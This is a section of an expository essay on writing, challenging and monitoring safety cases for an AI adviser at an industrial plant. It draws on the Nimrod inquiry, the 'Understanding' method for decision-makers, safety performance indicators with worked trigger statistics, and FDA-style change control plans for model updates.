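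### When the authors want the answer to be yes

The main criticism of safety cases is that they start from the conclusion. The people who write them usually work for a company that wants to use or sell the system. They begin with the top claim, that the system is safe, and then look for evidence to support it.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry severely criticised in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

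In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the aircraft's original manufacturers took four years to produce the Nimrod safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Forty per cent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases of the time as "self-fulfilling prophesies", written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe.

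The rail industry had similar problems. Haddon-Cave points out that an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in Britain had heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, relied too much on outside experts and aimed mostly at compliance. Auditors had checked the paperwork rather than what happened in practice.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted to keep them, but shorter and written by front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, set up in 2010, reports that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected four, including the new name (MAA, 2014). Who challenges the case probably matters more than its name, and there are three common ways to address that.

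The first is independent challenge. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who observed that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another to challenge its assumptions, and that the second person is often missing. Challengers also need to know the plant, because a consultant who has never visited it is unlikely to notice that operators prop open a valve during start-up. The challengers should include an experienced operator and a maintenance engineer from outside the project, with paid time to look for faults.

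The team should also record its search for counter-evidence. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false. For each defeater, the team should record whether it disproved the defeater, fixed the problem or left it open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether someone has excluded an awkward fact, whether the team has played down an expert's disagreement, and whether the case holds only because the team drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A team can undermine the search by listing weak objections that are easy to rebut, so the challengers should write part of the list. The Nimrod case also shows that leaving serious risks open at sign-off can be fatal. At the plant, an open defeater to any of the three supporting claims should block approval.

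Finally, a named person should accept the remaining risk in writing. If a committee approves the adviser, each member can assume that another has read the difficult parts of the argument. A single person who can refuse has a strong reason to read them, although a signature doesn't prove that the person understood them.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that this last problem is getting worse. AI tools can now write and summarise safety cases quickly, and the result may read well even if nobody involved understands the system. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand something complicated until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield therefore wants assessors to be able to examine understanding as they examine test results.

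Barrett and colleagues turned this idea into a method with two documents. An "Understanding Basis" extends the safety case by explaining how the evidence connects the argument to reality, which simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision, and where the case differs from what other fields would expect. A "Personal Understanding Statement" covers the decision-maker, who must understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show the ability to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise.

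For example, an assessor could ask the plant manager how the case would change if a shared sensor made the trip fail once in 100 demands after a joint failure. A manager who understands the case will see that the limit drops tenfold and that 153 runs are too few to support it. The assessor could also ask the manager to defend the case without AI assistance, or to find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

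Decision-makers can't understand everything, so the method lets them rely on other people's understanding if they say where they do so and why it is justified. They also keep a register of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. The plant manager, for example, needs to know why the trip is independent but not how the model's parameters work.

Over 12 weeks, a team of four tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write its software. They found the original case impossible to make, so they widened the system to include more controls and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. They also found gaps in their understanding when writing the personal statements. The results are encouraging, but the company was fictional and the method's developer supported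 the trial. The team also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands from one who has rehearsed.

The method also adds documents to a practice that Haddon-Cave thought already had too many. A plant with one adviser could use only the most valuable part, an hour of unscripted questions from the independent challengers, and keep the answers with the signature.

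### What can stop being true

The approval depends on the assumptions in the safety case, which can all change while the adviser stays the same. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues let the chance of meeting untested conditions grow with time. If that chance rose from five in ten thousand to two in a thousand, it would use up the detector's entire allowance, and even a perfect result on the original test would no longer be enough. A safety case should therefore have an expiry date as well as a list of things to watch.

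A system's performance can collapse at a fixed threshold even if it still ranks cases fairly well. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) tested software that looks for security flaws in code, using an alert threshold set on older code and applied to newer code. The system still ranked flawed code above sound code fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78, but no flawed code scored above the threshold, so it caught nothing. Monitoring the ranking alone would have given little sign of this failure.

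UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, links monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and someone has to investigate even if nobody has been hurt. This is better than collecting whatever data the software logs, because everyone knows in advance which claim a bad reading puts in doubt.

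The plant could use these indicators:

| Claim or assumption | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Two dangerous events a year | Five in one year | Recalculate the joint failure limit |
| The adviser is wrong 8% of the time | Eight wrong recommendations in one year | Return to silent operation and find the cause |
| Operators catch wrong advice | Five of 20 operators accept it in an exercise | Require a separate gauge check and retrain |
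| The trip is independent | Anyone disables it on the adviser's recommendation | Withdraw the adviser at once |
| Conditions match the tests | A new raw material or type of pump | Hide advice for that unit until engineers have tested it |

A high count can be bad luck, so it justifies an investigation and a temporary restriction. But a disabled trip removes the protection that the whole calculation depends on, so the company should act on the first case. The company should also write down what evidence it needs before lifting each restriction, or managers may lift it just because a month has passed without incident.

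### Why counting errors is slow

The adviser makes about 50 recommendations a year. If 8% are wrong, the plant can expect four errors a year, but the actual number will vary. If errors occur independently at an average of m a year, the chance of exactly k in one year is given by the Poisson formula:

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The plant wants a trigger that rarely goes off when m is still 4 but usually does if the error rate has doubled and m is 8. Adding up the probabilities gives:

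| Errors in a year that trigger action | False alarm at the normal rate | Doubled error rate missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 19% |
| 7 | 11% | 31% |
| 8 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 1% | 72% |

A trigger at eight errors raises a false alarm in 5% of years, but it misses a doubled error rate 45% of the time. Lowering the trigger to six catches more real problems, but about one year in five the plant would investigate an adviser whose error rate had not risen. No trigger can both avoid false alarms and catch real problems reliably, because 50 recommendations are too few.

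Counting errors over a longer period helps, but it delays detection. With a trigger at 13 errors in two years, the plant would miss a doubled error rate 19% of the time and raise a false alarm in 6% of two-year periods. By the end of a period with a doubled rate, operators would have received bad advice at twice the expected rate for two years. Pooling data from similar plants works better. Ten plants using the same adviser can expect 40 errors a year together, and a trigger at 52 would almost never miss a doubling, with a false alarm in about 4% of years. But pooled data can hide a problem at one plant, such as a new raw material that causes the adviser to make errors only there.

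The count also covers just one of the things that can go wrong. On the same assumption as before, that operators who reject wrong advice then act correctly, the joint failure probability depends on two rates:

| | Operators accept 10% of wrong advice | Operators accept 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser wrong 8% of the time | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Adviser wrong 16% of the time | 0.024 | 0.072 |

The pair stays within the limit of 0.05 after either change alone, but exceeds it after both. If one in five operators who reject wrong advice then fails to find the right procedure, doubling the error rate alone takes the pair over the limit, to 0.053.

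### What leading indicators add

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs and can provide much more data than errors do. One such indicator is how often operators accept wrong advice. Four wrong recommendations a year are far too few to show whether operators accept 10% or 40% of them, but the plant can give each of its 20 operators one wrong recommendation in a simulator exercise every few months and act if five or more accept it. This trigger raises a false alarm in 4% of rounds if the true acceptance rate is still 10%, and misses a rise to 40% in only 5% of rounds. The plant therefore learns far more from one round of exercises than from a year of counting errors, although operators may be more suspicious in the simulator than at work.

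This matters because people are likely to rely on the system more over time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes how each uneventful use may increase people's trust in a system without good reason. Severe failures would correct this, but they are too rare to do so in time. The paper presents this as a likely mechanism, not a measured one, but it fits the plant well, since an operator there would see a wrong recommendation about once in five years.

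Every recommendation, right or wrong, also provides other useful signs. Suppose operators take four minutes on average to check advice, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. Over three months, or about 12 checks, the average would typically vary by chance by only about 0.4 minutes, so a fall to 2.5 minutes would stand out. Readings outside the range of the tests are even more plentiful, since the sensors report all day.

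Leading indicators are only indirectly related to harm. For example, operators may check advice faster because they have become careless or because they have learned where to look. A fall in checking time should therefore prompt a simulator exercise rather than immediate withdrawal of the AI. The plant should also keep the list of indicators short, because each one adds to the chance of a false alarm, just as each gate adds to the chance of a wrongful rejection.

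### Which changes need a new decision

Suppliers update their products, sometimes every few weeks. Repeating every test after each update would be impractical, but if the operator ignored updates, the safety case would soon describe a different system from the one in use. What to reassess should depend on which evidence the update affects, which has little to do with how much code changed.

| Change | What the plant needs |
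|---|---|
| A fix to the way the adviser stores its logs | Identical answers on a fixed set of test events |
| A model retrained for the same task, with the same screen | Offline tests agreed in advance, then silent operation |
| New wording in the explanations | A new simulator test with operators |
| A new type of model, a new unit or more authority | A new decision, starting at the earliest gate the change affects |
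| Fewer staff on shift, or a trip that shares the adviser's sensor | A new decision, although the adviser itself is the same |

New wording may look trivial, but more persuasive explanations were enough to take the plant's original pair from 0.041 to 0.057.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can agree some changes with FDA in advance. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to FDA again. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application. According to FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, including the acceptance criteria, and assess their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long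 as it follows the plan. The device must keep its intended use, and other significant changes still need a new decision from FDA.

FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding and the plans are optional, but a manufacturer has to follow a plan that FDA has authorised. This seems a good compromise for a learned system, because the manufacturer has to commit to a pass mark before it sees how the new model performs.

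The plant could write a similar plan with its supplier. The plan might allow retraining once a year on new plant data, provided the new model does at least as well on unseen events, both overall and for each type of fault. The new model should be compared with the version the plant originally accepted. If each update were instead compared with the previous one and allowed to be one percentage point worse, an adviser that was wrong 8% of the time could be wrong 16% of the time after eight passing updates. Each update also needs fresh test events, just as a redesign does.

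None of this works unless the plant knows when the adviser has changed. A supplier that runs its product on another company's language model may receive a new version of that model without asking for it. The contract should therefore fix the version in use, require notice of any change, and let the plant keep the old version until the new one has passed.
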